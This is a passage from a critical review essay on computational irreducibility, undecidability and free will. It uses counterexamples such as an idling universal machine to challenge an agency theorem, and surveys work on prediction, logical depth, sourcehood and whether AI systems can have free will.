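Choosing a different set would not repair the theorem, even if it were the set of start states for which a given system of axioms leaves the question open, of which the halting agent has infinitely many. Azadi supposes that an algorithm R can compute s(t) from s(0) much faster than simulation, and uses R to check the property at t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Like ordinary simulation, this procedure finds every case in which the property eventually holds, but it cannot confirm all the cases in which it never holds,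 however quickly R computes each state. Azadi says only that a procedure for confirming all those cases would lead to a contradiction, so the proof never derives a contradiction from the existence of R.

### A universal machine that idles

A simple example shows that a system can have a very fast predictor even when a question about it is undecidable. The example is a universal machine with a timer added to its environment. After the machine's nth useful step, the timer starts at $2^n$ and counts down by one per step, and the machine does nothing until the timer reaches zero. The useful steps therefore happen at times 1, 4, 9, 18 and, in general, $2^n + n - 2$.

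The pauses don't affect whether the machine eventually halts, so its halting problem is still undecidable. But suppose we want to predict its state at time 1,000,000. The 19th useful step happens at time 524,305 and the 20th would happen at time 1,048,594, so a predictor can simulate 19 steps without the pauses and find by subtraction that the timer stands at 48,593 (unless the machine has already halted). For time one trillion, it simulates 39 steps. The work is polynomial in log t and in the length of the start state. Since this shortcut works from every start state, Theorem 3 is false for this machine whatever set we choose as $S_P$.

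Azadi's definition compares the predictor with the process as it actually runs, so the pauses count. A defender of the theorem could object that the pauses are artificial, and that the machine may be irreducible if we count only its useful steps. But many real agents also spend most of their time waiting, and an observer who knows when they will next act can skip the wait.

The example also shows that a better theorem would need to assume an efficient universal machine. Zwirn and Delahaye's result that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² n depends on this assumption. Their proof uses a universal machine that can carry out t steps of another machine in about t log t steps of its own. The idling machine needs about $2^t$ steps, so the result does not apply to it. An efficient universal machine has undecidable questions, and no method can speed it up greatly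 over its start states as a whole. Both facts follow from its efficient universality, but neither implies the other.

### A machine with a step limit

The converse of Theorem 3 fails too. Consider an agent whose start state contains a program p, an input x and a number N. The agent runs p on x for at most N steps, switches on a lamp if p stops within that time, and then never changes again. Every reachability question about this agent is decidable, provided that a predictor can check the property in a given state. The predictor can run the agent until it stops changing and check every state along the way.

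Yet the time hierarchy theorem implies that no predictor that is right for every p, x and N can always tell in far fewer than N steps whether the lamp will come on. The start state can be short even when the run is long, because an N of about a trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write. A general predictor always reaches an answer eventually, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the start state.

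All four combinations are therefore possible:

| | A large shortcut exists for every start state | No large shortcut works for all start states |
|---|---|---|
| **All reachability questions are decidable** | Thermostat | Agent with a step limit |
| **Some reachability question is undecidable** | Universal machine that idles | Efficient universal machine |

### Simulating Rule 110

Azadi argues for irreducibility differently in Corollary 1, which states that every autonomous system can perform irreducible computations. The proof uses Rule 110 as the example. By Theorem 1, the agent can simulate Rule 110. Azadi argues that a shortcut for the simulation would imply one for Rule 110, which contradicts its "established irreducibility". But Theorem 1 is false, and the irreducibility of Rule 110 is only a conjecture.

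The argument would have another gap even if both of these assumptions were true. Suppose the idling machine simulates Rule 110. A predictor can find the machine's state at time 1,000,000 by carrying out its 19 useful steps. This is a huge shortcut for predicting the machine but not for predicting Rule 110, because the predictor still performs every step of Rule 110 that the machine has simulated. A simulation inherits irreducibility only if it isn't much slower than the original process.

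The corollary is also weaker than the claim that autonomous systems *are* irreducible. A desktop computer can run Rule 110, but while it is only displaying a clock, anyone can predict what the screen will show in an hour.

### Bits and steps in Definition 3

Azadi's Definition 3 first describes irreducibility in words. A process P is irreducible if, for almost all inputs i, no algorithm computes P(i) significantly more efficiently than running the process. This is close to Wolfram's idea. The formal version requires a constant c such that, for almost all inputs,

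$$K_U(P(i)\,|\,i) \ge \mathrm{TimeComplexity}_P(i) - c$$

The left side is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns i into P(i), and the right side is a number of steps. But the process is itself a program that turns i into P(i), so if its length in the language of U is k, the left side is at most k for every input. The inequality can therefore hold only if the process finishes within k + c steps on almost all inputs.

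A program that runs Rule 110 for as many steps as its input specifies does not meet this condition, because its running time grows without limit while k stays the same. The same is true of every other long computation that people have proposed as irreducible. But any process that always finishes within B steps meets the condition, since we can choose c = B. The definition therefore includes quick processes, such as one step of the thermostat, and excludes those for which a shortcut would matter.

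Azadi adds that the definition "focuses on the time or effort required for prediction". That is clearly the intention, but Kolmogorov complexity cannot measure either, because it places no limit on how long the shortest program may run.

### The information in a trajectory

Proposition 2 makes a similar claim about the whole trajectory $X_t = (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_t)$ of a deterministic, irreducible system. It states that $K(X_t|s_0)$ grows at least in proportion to t, so that each step adds a constant amount of incompressible information. But a short program can print the entire trajectory if it contains the transition rules and the number t. For a fixed system this gives

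$$K(X_t|s_0) \le \log_2 t + 2\log_2\log_2 t + c$$

where the middle term marks where the number t ends and c covers the rules. For a million steps, writing t takes 20 bits. If each step added even a thousandth of a bit, the trajectory would need a thousand.

In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) prove that if a computable system never returns to an earlier state, the complexity of its state at time t differs from the complexity of the number t by at most a constant. The state's complexity therefore grows no faster than about log t, and it is much lower than log t when t has a short description, such as $t = 2^{1000}$.

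A trajectory can contain a new bit at every step if the observer does not know the start state. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed system reads an n-bit string from its tape, one symbol per step, and the observer sees only the symbol being read. If the string is incompressible, the observer's record is incompressible too, even for someone who knows the system's rules exactly. But all the information was already in the start state, which Proposition 2 assumes the observer knows. Coin tosses during the run would also add information, but they would make the system nondeterministic.

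Azadi describes the information as new to an observer with limited resources. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make this idea precise in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Their *time-bounded entropy* is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the best model the observer has time to run, where "best" also takes the model's length into account. They apply it to a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. The output has only k bits of ordinary entropy, but for a polynomial-time observer its time-bounded entropy is almost n bits. This result assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved.

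A deterministic computation can therefore produce information that is new to an observer with limited time, but the observer in this theorem does not know the seed. The outside predictor knows the start state, which here includes the seed, so it can run the generator itself. The output is new to this predictor only in the sense that it takes time to compute.

Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton, given the starting row. The models quickly learned Rule 15, made slow but continued progress on Rule 54, and made none on Rule 30. The failure on Rule 30 fits its reputation for being irreducible, but is weak evidence that it is. Direct simulation takes only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, so the models failed to learn something that is easy to compute.

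### Measures that count time

To say that a result is costly to compute, a measure has to include time. One such measure is *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity*, which considers only programs that finish within b steps:

$$K^b(x|y) = \min_p \{\, |p| : U(p,y) = x \text{ within } b \text{ steps} \,\}$$

*Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) uses several variants, including ones for randomised programs. Leonid Levin's version has no fixed time limit and instead adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

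Suppose a trillion-step run produces a string of 1,000 bits, and the rules and the number of steps take up 100 bits. If b is large enough for the whole run, the string's complexity given the start state is at most about 100 bits. If b is only a million and there is no shortcut, the shortest program may have to contain the string and print it, which takes about 1,000 bits. Azadi seems to have this difference in mind.

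The difference appears only if b is smaller than the time the process needs. Finzi and colleagues note that the output of a pseudorandom generator has low time-bounded complexity under any polynomial time limit long enough to run the generator, because the seed and the generator together form a short, fast program.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, which Azadi mentions as a possible refinement, combines program length and running time in one definition. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object *d-deep with s bits of significance* if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. In the example above, the program that prints the 1,000-bit string is fast, but a description of the start state, the rules and the number of steps could replace most of it. If the start state is simple and every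 other fast program is similarly compressible, the string is deep. Bennett also calls an object y *deep relative to x* if all the nearly shortest programs for computing y from x are slow. This is a reasonable way to say that an agent's later state is easy to describe, given its start state, but slow to compute.

Under what Bennett calls a slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, so a deep state is evidence of a long computation. But a long run need not produce a deep state, as the idling machine shows. Depth can even decrease. In a finite reversible automaton, an extremely long run can destroy the evidence of its history, and a short, fast program can then generate the state directly.

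Depth is also hard to establish. Bennett notes that nobody can exhibit a system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses, because nobody knows whether P equals PSPACE.

### A theorem about growing complexity

Undecidability is connected to some measures of this kind, but the connection does not support Theorem 3. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues model an evolving organism as a computable system, and count it as adapted at a given time if a short program can compute its environment from its state. They use a measure called *sophistication*, roughly the length of the structured part of a state's shortest description, without the random part.

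They show that if an algorithm can list the times at which the organism is adapted, the sophistication of those times stays almost constant along some infinite subsequence. Since the complexity of a state is tied to the complexity of its time, the sophistication of the adapted states is limited too. They conclude that if a system's sophistication keeps growing without large drops, the question of when it is adapted must be undecidable. They prove similar limits for a version of logical depth.

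The theorem therefore shows that a certain kind of growth in complexity implies undecidability. Theorem 3 would need undecidability to imply that no fast predictor exists, and this result does not show that.

### Four barriers to prediction

The word "irreducibility" has encouraged some of this confusion. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), for example, counts both undecidability and intractability among its forms. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* keeps them apart, as part of a framework called Kolmogorov Theory, which treats agents as systems that compress their observations into models. It distinguishes four barriers:

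- The *resource barrier* applies when simulation would give the answer but costs too much to carry out.
- The *weak barrier* applies when simulation works but has no general shortcut.
- The *strong barrier* applies when a question about an unbounded family of systems is undecidable.
- The *algorithmic barrier* concerns short laws for a summary of the system's states. There may be no such law, and no algorithm can always find the best one even if there is.

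The strong barrier applies to the idling machine but the weak one doesn't, and the reverse is true for the agent with a step limit. Someone predicting Rule 90 a trillion steps ahead faces only the resource barrier, and only if they don't know the formula. Real agents have finite memory, so the strong barrier doesn't apply to them, but the other three can.

The preprint is less convincing where it uses the uncomputability of K to make Wolfram's idea precise. Uncomputability implies that no algorithm can always find the *shortest* program for a given trajectory, but a predictor needs a *fast* program, which can be longer. For example, matrix squaring quickly predicts the state of the heater in the third section, whether or not a shorter description exists.

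## Unpredictability and the source of an agent's acts

Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two jobs makes a choice that nobody could have predicted. But because the toss determined it, the choice seems less their own than if they had thought it over and taken the job all their friends expected. Random unpredictability therefore doesn't make an act a person's own. Azadi's agents are instead unpredictable because their behaviour is hard to compute. Showing that they are unpredictable in this way doesn't show whether it makes their acts more their own than randomness would.

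Many philosophers treat *sourcehood*, being the true origin of one's acts, as part of free will. *Compatibilists* hold that people can have free will even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. *Incompatibilists* deny this.

### Wolfram on apparent freedom

Wolfram proposed irreducibility as the origin of "the apparent freedom of human will". Nerve cells presumably follow definite laws, as the cells of an automaton do. But if the brain as a whole carries out an irreducible computation, even an observer who knows the rule for every nerve cell can't predict the person's decisions from a simpler law and has to work through the computation. Wolfram thinks people are noticing this gap between rules and behaviour when they call a system free, whether it is a brain or an automaton.

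Wolfram says that in practice the main sign of freedom is that we cannot readily predict what a system does, since a successful prediction would show that something determined its behaviour. But in a deterministic system something determines the behaviour whether or not anyone can predict it. Selmer Bringsjord made a similar objection in 2013. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, quote his verdict that Wolfram's explanation is "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". The explanation may account for why people appear to be free, but it does not show that they are.

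Wolfram also uses his idea to explain why people hold young children and animals less responsible for their actions. He suggests that their computations are less sophisticated, which leaves the outcome less free of the environment and the underlying rules. This is hard to reconcile with his view that systems with very simple rules can perform computations as sophisticated as those of any other system, because the two views together imply that Rule 110 is at least as responsible as a child.

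### Lloyd's two arguments

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) also tries to explain the impression of freedom, but with theorems. He calls anything that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision a *decider*. A thermostat is a decider, and so is a phone's operating system when it chooses which app to run next. Lloyd models decider number d as a Turing machine that receives a description k of a problem and either answers 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", or runs forever without answering.

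Let f(d, k) be decider d's answer to problem k, or "fail" if d never answers. An algorithm that computed f for every d and k would solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can predict all deciders. Adding randomness or quantum mechanics to the deciders would not make them easier to predict.

Real decisions have deadlines, however. Lloyd's example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee in time. He therefore counts a decider's failure to answer within T steps as a "no", where T can grow with the length of d and k. This makes f computable, but any general predictor must sometimes take longer than the decider. The argument applies the time hierarchy theorem from the second section to decisions. If a predictor always met the deadline, one could build a decider g that uses it to predict g's own answer and then gives the opposite.

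The theorem concerns one predictor for all deciders, and it guarantees difficulty only for some decisions, such as those of g. So it doesn't support Lloyd's conclusion that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. Lloyd himself gives a counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. She presumably relied on his past orders, which takes much less effort than simulating his deliberation.

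Lloyd's explanation works better for self-prediction. The same reasoning shows that a universal decider cannot answer every question about its own future decisions. If it has a deadline, it cannot always answer them in the time it needs to decide. Deciders therefore often have to finish deliberating to find out what they will do, and Lloyd thinks this is why they feel free. He adds that the feeling would survive if a neuroscientist monitoring the person's brain learned the decision first. On his account, then, a decider can feel free even if outsiders can predict its decisions, so the feeling is not evidence that outside prediction is impossible.

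Lloyd's "Turing test" consists of four questions that a decider asks itself. Is it a decider? Does it reason in a way that a computer could in principle simulate? Can it model its own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can it predict its own decisions? A decider that truthfully answers "yes" to the first three and "no" to the last is likely to believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself, but Lloyd thinks an operating system could pass. He accepts that passing does not imply consciousness, and that someone could build a trivial automaton that gives the right four answers whatever it is asked.

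### The cook and the safe

Krumm and Müller look for a computational property that bears on whether an agent really is the source of its acts. They imagine a cook, John, who chooses among thousands of possible breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One evening, researchers scan his apartment and his brain in perfect detail. They load the scan into a powerful computer, lock it in a safe, and let it simulate the night and the following morning. Krumm and Müller assume that physics is deterministic and computable, so the simulation correctly predicts his breakfast.

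*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, separates two cases. If the computer finishes before breakfast, the researchers can tell John afterwards that it had the answer before he thought of his wife. If it finishes later, they can open the safe in front of him and argue that its contents depended only on his state the night before, so his thoughts that morning made no difference. John faces the same challenge either way, because something seems to have reproduced his decision without the thoughts he considers essential to it. Krumm and Müller conclude that the speed of the prediction cannot affect whether he acted freely.

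If they are right, irreducibility is the wrong property for this purpose because it concerns speed. The safe matters to the example because it keeps the prediction from influencing John.

Krumm and Müller think the important question is whether the simulation contained counterparts of John's thoughts and emotions. If the computer could find the answer without such counterparts, John would have reason to worry. But perhaps every successful simulation has to include something that corresponds to remembering his wife. They propose to identify John with the relevant structures in his brain, not with the matter that carries them. On this view, the safe would have contained another copy of John, and John would still be the source of the decision.

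A process has *computational sourcehood* if reproducing its outputs typically requires an almost exact, step-by-step simulation of everything functionally relevant in the process, no matter how long the simulation takes. "Typically" allows for exceptions. For example, Lloyd's wife could predict his usual lunch order, but perhaps not what he would choose from an unfamiliar menu.

A system can have computational sourcehood without being irreducible, although Krumm and Müller expect sourcehood to rule out any essential speed-up. The idling machine from the previous section pauses for longer and longer between useful steps. A predictor can skip the pauses, so the machine is reducible. But if only the useful steps are relevant, the machine may still have computational sourcehood, because the predictor may have to reproduce every one of them. The heater has neither property, because repeatedly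 squaring its matrix gives a distant state without most of the states in between.

### When one machine simulates another

Krumm and Müller conjecture that a large class of Turing machines have computational sourcehood. If T is such a machine, any universal machine U that reproduces T's outputs will pass through copies of T's successive states for most inputs. The conjecture cannot cover every input, because U might have a few answers stored in a table.

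Textbook universal machines work this way. In the construction that Krumm and Müller take from Hennie's textbook, U's tape holds T's rules, the contents of T's tape, and a buffer for T's current state and the symbol it is scanning. U copies the state and symbol into the buffer, searches for the matching rule, updates T's tape and begins again. At the start of each cycle, anyone can read T's complete *configuration* (its internal state, tape contents and head positions) from U's tape.

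To extend this to all universal machines, Krumm and Müller define a *simulation preorder*. Let $C_T(x,t)$ be the configuration of T after t steps on input x. A read-out function φ turns each configuration of another machine T′ into a configuration of T, or into a blank result if T′ is partway through a simulated step. T′ simulates T, written $T \preceq_S T'$, if some φ from an agreed set S recovers

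$$C_T(x,0),\; C_T(x,1),\; C_T(x,2),\; \dots$$

in order from the run of T′ on x, for every input x, once the blank results are dropped. The relation is a preorder because every machine simulates itself, and because a machine that simulates T′ also simulates anything that T′ simulates.

The first version of the conjecture is that for every universal machine U and every machine T,

$$T \preceq_S U(p_T\,\cdot)$$

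where $p_T$ is a description of T that U receives in front of T's input. A wasteful machine refutes it. Given an input of n bits, this machine computes the $2^n$-th prime on its work tape, then halts without printing anything. For a 20-bit input, that is the 1,048,576th prime. But a universal machine can recognise the description of this program and halt at once, which gives the same empty output without computing a single prime. Adding unused internal states to the wasteful machine produces infinitely many more counterexamples.

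The next version covers only a large class of machines that are neither trivial nor extremely inefficient, and Krumm and Müller leave the exact class open. They also require an algorithm that finds the read-out function from T's description. In the 2021 version, they tried requiring only infinitely many machines, but infinitely many near-copies of a single machine would meet that requirement.

The restriction makes efficiency partly relevant again. It now matters whether John's deliberation contains steps that a predictor could leave out, though the predictor's speed still doesn't matter. If John would have made the omelette without remembering his wife, a simulation could omit that memory and still predict his breakfast correctly.

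### Clocks and encrypted tapes

The conjecture also depends on which read-out functions belong to S. If S contains only the function that leaves every configuration unchanged, a machine can simulate only machines that go through exactly the same configurations. If S contains every computable function, even a machine that only counts its own steps simulates every machine. Such a machine can ignore its input and write another 1 on its tape at every step. After t steps, a read-out function can count the 1s, run T on the input for t steps itself, and report the result.

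Restricting S to linear-time functions does not exclude this trick. The clock's tape holds t symbols, so the read-out function can run T for t steps in the time it takes to read the tape.

A set of truly simple functions would exclude the clock, but it would also exclude some real simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that carries out every step of T but encrypts T's work tape, apart from the cell in use. It encrypts the bit in cell i by adding a bit $a_i$, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The bits $a_i$ come from a fixed function that takes exponentially long to compute. When the simulated head moves, the machine encrypts the old cell, decrypts the new one and erases its intermediate calculations. Recovering T's configuration then means decrypting almost the whole tape, which no simple function can do. The argument is informal and assumes, among other things, that there is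 no indirect way to work out the tape's contents.

The final version of the conjecture therefore requires φ to preserve structure, even if φ is hard to compute. If φ turns a configuration u of U into a configuration c of T, and c′ is close to c, differing by only one bit for example, then φ must turn some configuration of U close to u into c′.

A counting argument shows that the clock fails this test. Suppose that T, given a 20-bit input, writes $2^{80}$ bits before it halts. Changing any one of these bits gives a close neighbour of the final configuration, so there are $2^{80}$ such neighbours. The input and the time determine the clock's configuration, and Krumm and Müller measure the distance between two configurations by adding the difference in input to the difference in time. With a 20-bit input, fewer than $2^{80}$ clock configurations lie within distance 20 of the original one, so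 at least one neighbour has no representation that close. The encrypting machine does better because it encrypts each bit separately, so changing one bit of T's tape changes only one bit of the encrypted version.

The final version is still not mathematically precise. Krumm and Müller do not define the class of machines or what "close" means in general, and they doubt that counting differing bits is the right measure. Their lemmas show that some choices of S are unsuitable but do not prove that any process has computational sourcehood.

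Even a proof of the conjecture would not make sourcehood a test for agency. If the conjecture holds for a large class of Turing machines, that class probably includes many that pursue no goal and regulate nothing. Sourcehood might show that a decision depends on the system's own inner steps, but we would need other reasons to call the system an agent.

Azadi adapts sourcehood as a definition, which does not show that any agent satisfies it. Undecidability would not show this either, because it implies that every predictor fails for some start states, whereas sourcehood concerns what predictors have to do when they succeed. The agent with a step limit in the previous section has no undecidable reachability questions, but it may well have computational sourcehood.

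### Agency without computational difficulty

Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, denies that computational difficulty implies agency. In his account, a substantive agent has several coherent ways to continue, and nothing before the act fixes which one will happen. The act itself fixes that, and the agent is the source of the act. If an earlier mechanism fixes the act, then the act is fixed in advance, however hard it is to compute. Every agent in Azadi's deterministic model therefore fails Clech's test, since the transition functions and the start state allow only one continuation.

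John also fails Clech's condition for agency, because Krumm and Müller assume determinism. The computer locked in the safe would not deprive him of agency by itself, since Clech disregards foreknowledge that is completely cut off from the agent's situation. Krumm and Müller are looking for a compatibilist notion of sourcehood, which Clech considers too weak, and no theorem about simulation can settle that disagreement.

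Clech starts from agency and adds assumptions about possible predictors and the records that acts leave behind. From these he derives that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check can't be solved quickly. He doesn't claim to have shown that human decisions satisfy the added assumptions.

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, considers unpredictability neither necessary nor helpful for free will. He sets three conditions for free will: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it has alternative courses of action, and those states make the difference to what it does. He tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether they belong to a good explanation of its behaviour. This test follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts a system as intentional if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable"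 when an observer attributes beliefs and desires to it.

Being predictable in this way is evidence for agency. List contrasts a premeditated crime with harm done by a sleepwalker. A friend who knew of the plan might have predicted the crime, while perhaps nobody foresaw the sleepwalker's actions, yet judges hold the planner responsible. Such predictability is compatible with irreducibility, because an observer can predict that a chess engine will defend its king without knowing a shortcut for computing its exact move.

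AI systems can meet List's conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, examined two agents built on language models and concluded that generative AI meets all three. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites evidence that people ascribe free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious. That evidence concerns how people use the term, and List could reply that his conditions identify the capacity that matters in practice.

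### Agency as something other than computation

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that agency is not computational. An organism's world has indefinitely many features that might matter, and the organism has to establish which are relevant before it can solve any problem. A paramecium, for example, is so small that it has to drill through water as if through syrup, whereas a porpoise hardly notices the viscosity. What is relevant depends on the organism's goals, which ultimately come from its need to keep itself alive. Algorithms, by contrast, work in a "small world" whose problems are already well defined. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that only organisms are true agents, although algorithms can imitate parts of what organisms do.

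They claim that an algorithm can solve only problems that its rules already contain, "explicitly or implicitly". This is difficult to test, because whenever a program solves an unfamiliar problem, one can reply that its rules implicitly contained the problem.

Their claim, like Rosen's in the third section, would not support Azadi's argument even if it were true. The outside predictor would fail because nobody could give it a complete description of the organism, not because of the undecidability theorems.

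Those theorems can still apply under the weaker claim that an organism can be modelled exactly as a computation. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands point out that a system doesn't have to compute for someone to model it as a computation. A Watt governor, for example, regulates a steam engine through its mechanical design, and most people would deny that it computes anything. But a predictor needs only an accurate model. If an exact computational model of an organism exists, any proof that the model has no shortcut also limits prediction of the organism, whether or not the organism is itself a computer.

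### Azadi's exclusion of AI

Azadi defines an agent as a computational system, and the conditions for autonomy in Definition 4 concern states, actions and coupling to an environment. But Definition 13 denies genuine agency to every AI system, however complex. These positions are hard to reconcile. A language model with an external memory can keep internal states, generate actions from them, and read from and write to its environment. If the memory is unlimited, the system can simulate a universal machine, as the fourth section described, and some questions about its behaviour are then undecidable. Azadi's reasons for calling an organism an agent apply equally to this system.

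Azadi also writes that real agency requires producing new computational solutions instead of retrieving ready-made ones. This requirement excludes a lookup table but not AI in general. For example, a chess engine has no stored answer to retrieve when it searches a position nobody has reached before.

One way to defend the exclusion is to require biological self-production, but then self-production would separate agents from machines, and irreducibility would no longer be the foundation of agency, contrary to Azadi's title. Another is to agree with Jaeger and colleagues that agency is not computational, but that would undermine the use of theorems about Turing machines to explain agency.

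Azadi's companion paper, *Naturalizing Free Will*, treats freedom as a matter of degree and roots it in the organisation of living things. It also relies on real indeterminacy in nature, which the formal model leaves out because its transition functions are deterministic. The computational argument would be more consistent without Definition 13, but it would then have to count an AI system as an agent if the system had the same computational properties as an organism that counted as one.

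## When the prediction can reach the agent

The predictors in the previous sections are hidden, meaning their answers never affect the agent. But voters read polls and traders read market forecasts, and both may act differently as a result. If an agent can learn what someone has predicted, a correct public prediction may be impossible even when the agent's behaviour is very easy to compute.

### A device that does the opposite

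*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box, which needs only a simple circuit, reads a prediction of which light it will flash and then flashes the other one.

A hidden predictor who sees what someone else has fed into the box only has to pick the other colour. But a predictor who must feed in its own prediction always fails, because "green" produces red and "red" produces green. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write this as an equation. Let the prediction P and the act A each be 0 or 1. The box makes A equal to 1 − P, and a correct prediction requires P = A, so

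$$P = 1 - P$$

which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Extra information or computing power makes no difference. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. Then everyone can work out that the box will produce 1, including the predictor, which still can't announce this without making it false.

Ismael uses the box to examine Laplace's claim that an intelligence with complete knowledge of the present could calculate the whole future. She answers that nothing inside the universe could have that knowledge. Because no signal travels faster than light, some influences on tomorrow's events cannot have reached the predictor today. This is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's intelligence could be part of the world it predicts, but it isn't needed to explain the box, because the predictor there already knows the only rule that matters.

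### Scriven's avoider

Keeping a prediction secret doesn't help if the agent can work it out. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a person, the *avoider*, who must choose between several options and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option to take. The avoider knows all the predictor's data and can calculate what follows from them before having to choose.

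Suppose the data implied, correctly, that the avoider would take option 3. The avoider would infer from the same data that the predictor expects option 3, and would take another. The data therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all. Scriven thinks this is worse for the predictor than the ordinary problem that announcing a prediction can defeat it: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

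The avoider could also choose at random, but with n options the predictor would then have a 1 in n chance of being right, whereas it has no chance if the avoider works out the prediction and avoids it. Other observers may still do better than the predictor, because anyone who knows the prediction can at least rule out that option, and if there are only two options, they know which one the avoider will choose. The avoider could try to prove these observers wrong too, but Scriven notes that with n options, an avoider can be sure of proving only n − 1 predictors wrong.

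### Who finishes first?

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. The predictor's failure matters only if it had enough time to finish, and the avoider can be sure of escaping only if it finishes too. But each calculation has to take account of the other, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both can finish.

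Suppose each side has to simulate the other and so needs more steps than the other uses. Then they can't both finish, whatever their step limits are. If the predictor has a million steps and the avoider has 900,000, the avoider runs out of steps and has to make a default choice, which the predictor can foresee. If the numbers are reversed, the predictor has to guess, and the avoider can foresee the guess.

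Scriven's argument therefore shows that for every predictor there is some possible avoider that escapes it, but not that a single avoider could escape every predictor, as he wanted to show. Giving the avoider unlimited time doesn't establish the stronger claim, because the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and each might wait forever for the other. The weaker claim resembles Lloyd's result for deciders with a deadline.

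The box with two lights defeats every predictor that has to announce its answer. Rummens and Cuypers require the prediction to be given at a fixed time before the act, which leaves the box time to respond. Since the box reads the answer instead of calculating it, a faster predictor would also fail.

### Announced predictions that come true

An agent that reacts to predictions can sometimes be predicted correctly even when it hears the prediction. If f(P) is what the agent does after hearing prediction P, the prediction is correct when P = f(P). Every prediction is correct if the agent always does what was predicted, and only one is correct if it ignores predictions.

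Many such equations have a solution, although Rummens and Cuypers expect that in general they have none. An agent can respond to an announced prediction of 0 or 1 by following one of four rules: do what was predicted, do the opposite, always do 0, or always do 1. Only doing the opposite makes every prediction false. With n options, the share of rules that make every prediction false is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is a quarter for n = 2 and approaches 37% as n grows. Real agents don't follow rules drawn at random, and some are deliberately contrary.

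Predicting a percentage can be easier. Scriven says an avoider can falsify statistical predictions as well. If the predictor announces that the avoider will pick from the first half of the options r% of the time, the avoider can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But an announcement of 50% would then be correct. More generally, if the true percentage changes continuously with the announced one, at least one announcement is correct, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal, where the two percentages are equal. To falsify every announcement, the avoider's response must jump somewhere, for example from "always" to "never" when r reaches 50.

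Many predictions have no noticeable effect on what they predict. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, an astronomer's calculations of Jupiter's orbit have a negligible gravitational effect on it.

### Two devices in one universe

David Wolpert's theory of *inference devices*, published in 2008, treats both sides as predictors. Clech notes that the limits it places on inference do not depend on the laws of physics. An inference device has a set-up, which includes the question someone puts to it, and a yes-or-no conclusion. One can picture the set-up as a dial and the conclusion as a lamp that lights for "yes". The device can infer a quantity if, for each yes-or-no question about the quantity's value, some dial setting guarantees that the lamp gives the right answer. The guarantee must hold in every possible history of the universe in which the dial has that setting. It doesn't matter how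 or when the device reaches its answer, so the theory covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

Suppose two devices can each infer the state of the other's lamp. Each device's dial must then have a setting for "Is the other lamp on?" and one for "Is the other lamp off?". Suppose also that any setting of one dial can occur with any setting of the other. If one dial is set to "on?" and the other to "off?", and both devices are right, the first setting requires the lamps to match and the second requires them to differ. The lamps can't do both, so two such devices can't infer each other, although one may be able to infer the other.

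The theorem shows that success can't be guaranteed, but it still allows frequent success. If both dials are set to "on?" or both to "off?", both answers can be right. In the other two of the four combinations, at least one answer must be wrong.

A device can't infer the state of its own lamp either, because no answer to "Is this lamp off?" is correct. Ismael gives a similar example of asking an oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If someone asks instead whether the answer will be "yes", either answer would be correct.

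### Learning to predict an opponent

Scriven's avoider wants to be unpredictable. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that ordinary self-interest can have a similar effect. Its main example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ.

If both players know that each round is played for one dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability one half. Neither can foresee the other's next move, but both can correctly predict its probabilities, which is all Foster and Young require of a predictor.

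They then add a small random amount to each payoff before the first round. The players know how these amounts were drawn, but each sees only their own payoffs. They play forever and see every past move. Each forecasts the other's behaviour and always maximises expected payoff given that forecast, usually counting later rounds for less than earlier ones. The forecasts may come from any learning rule that uses only observed moves. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player is certain never to learn to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error in that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero.

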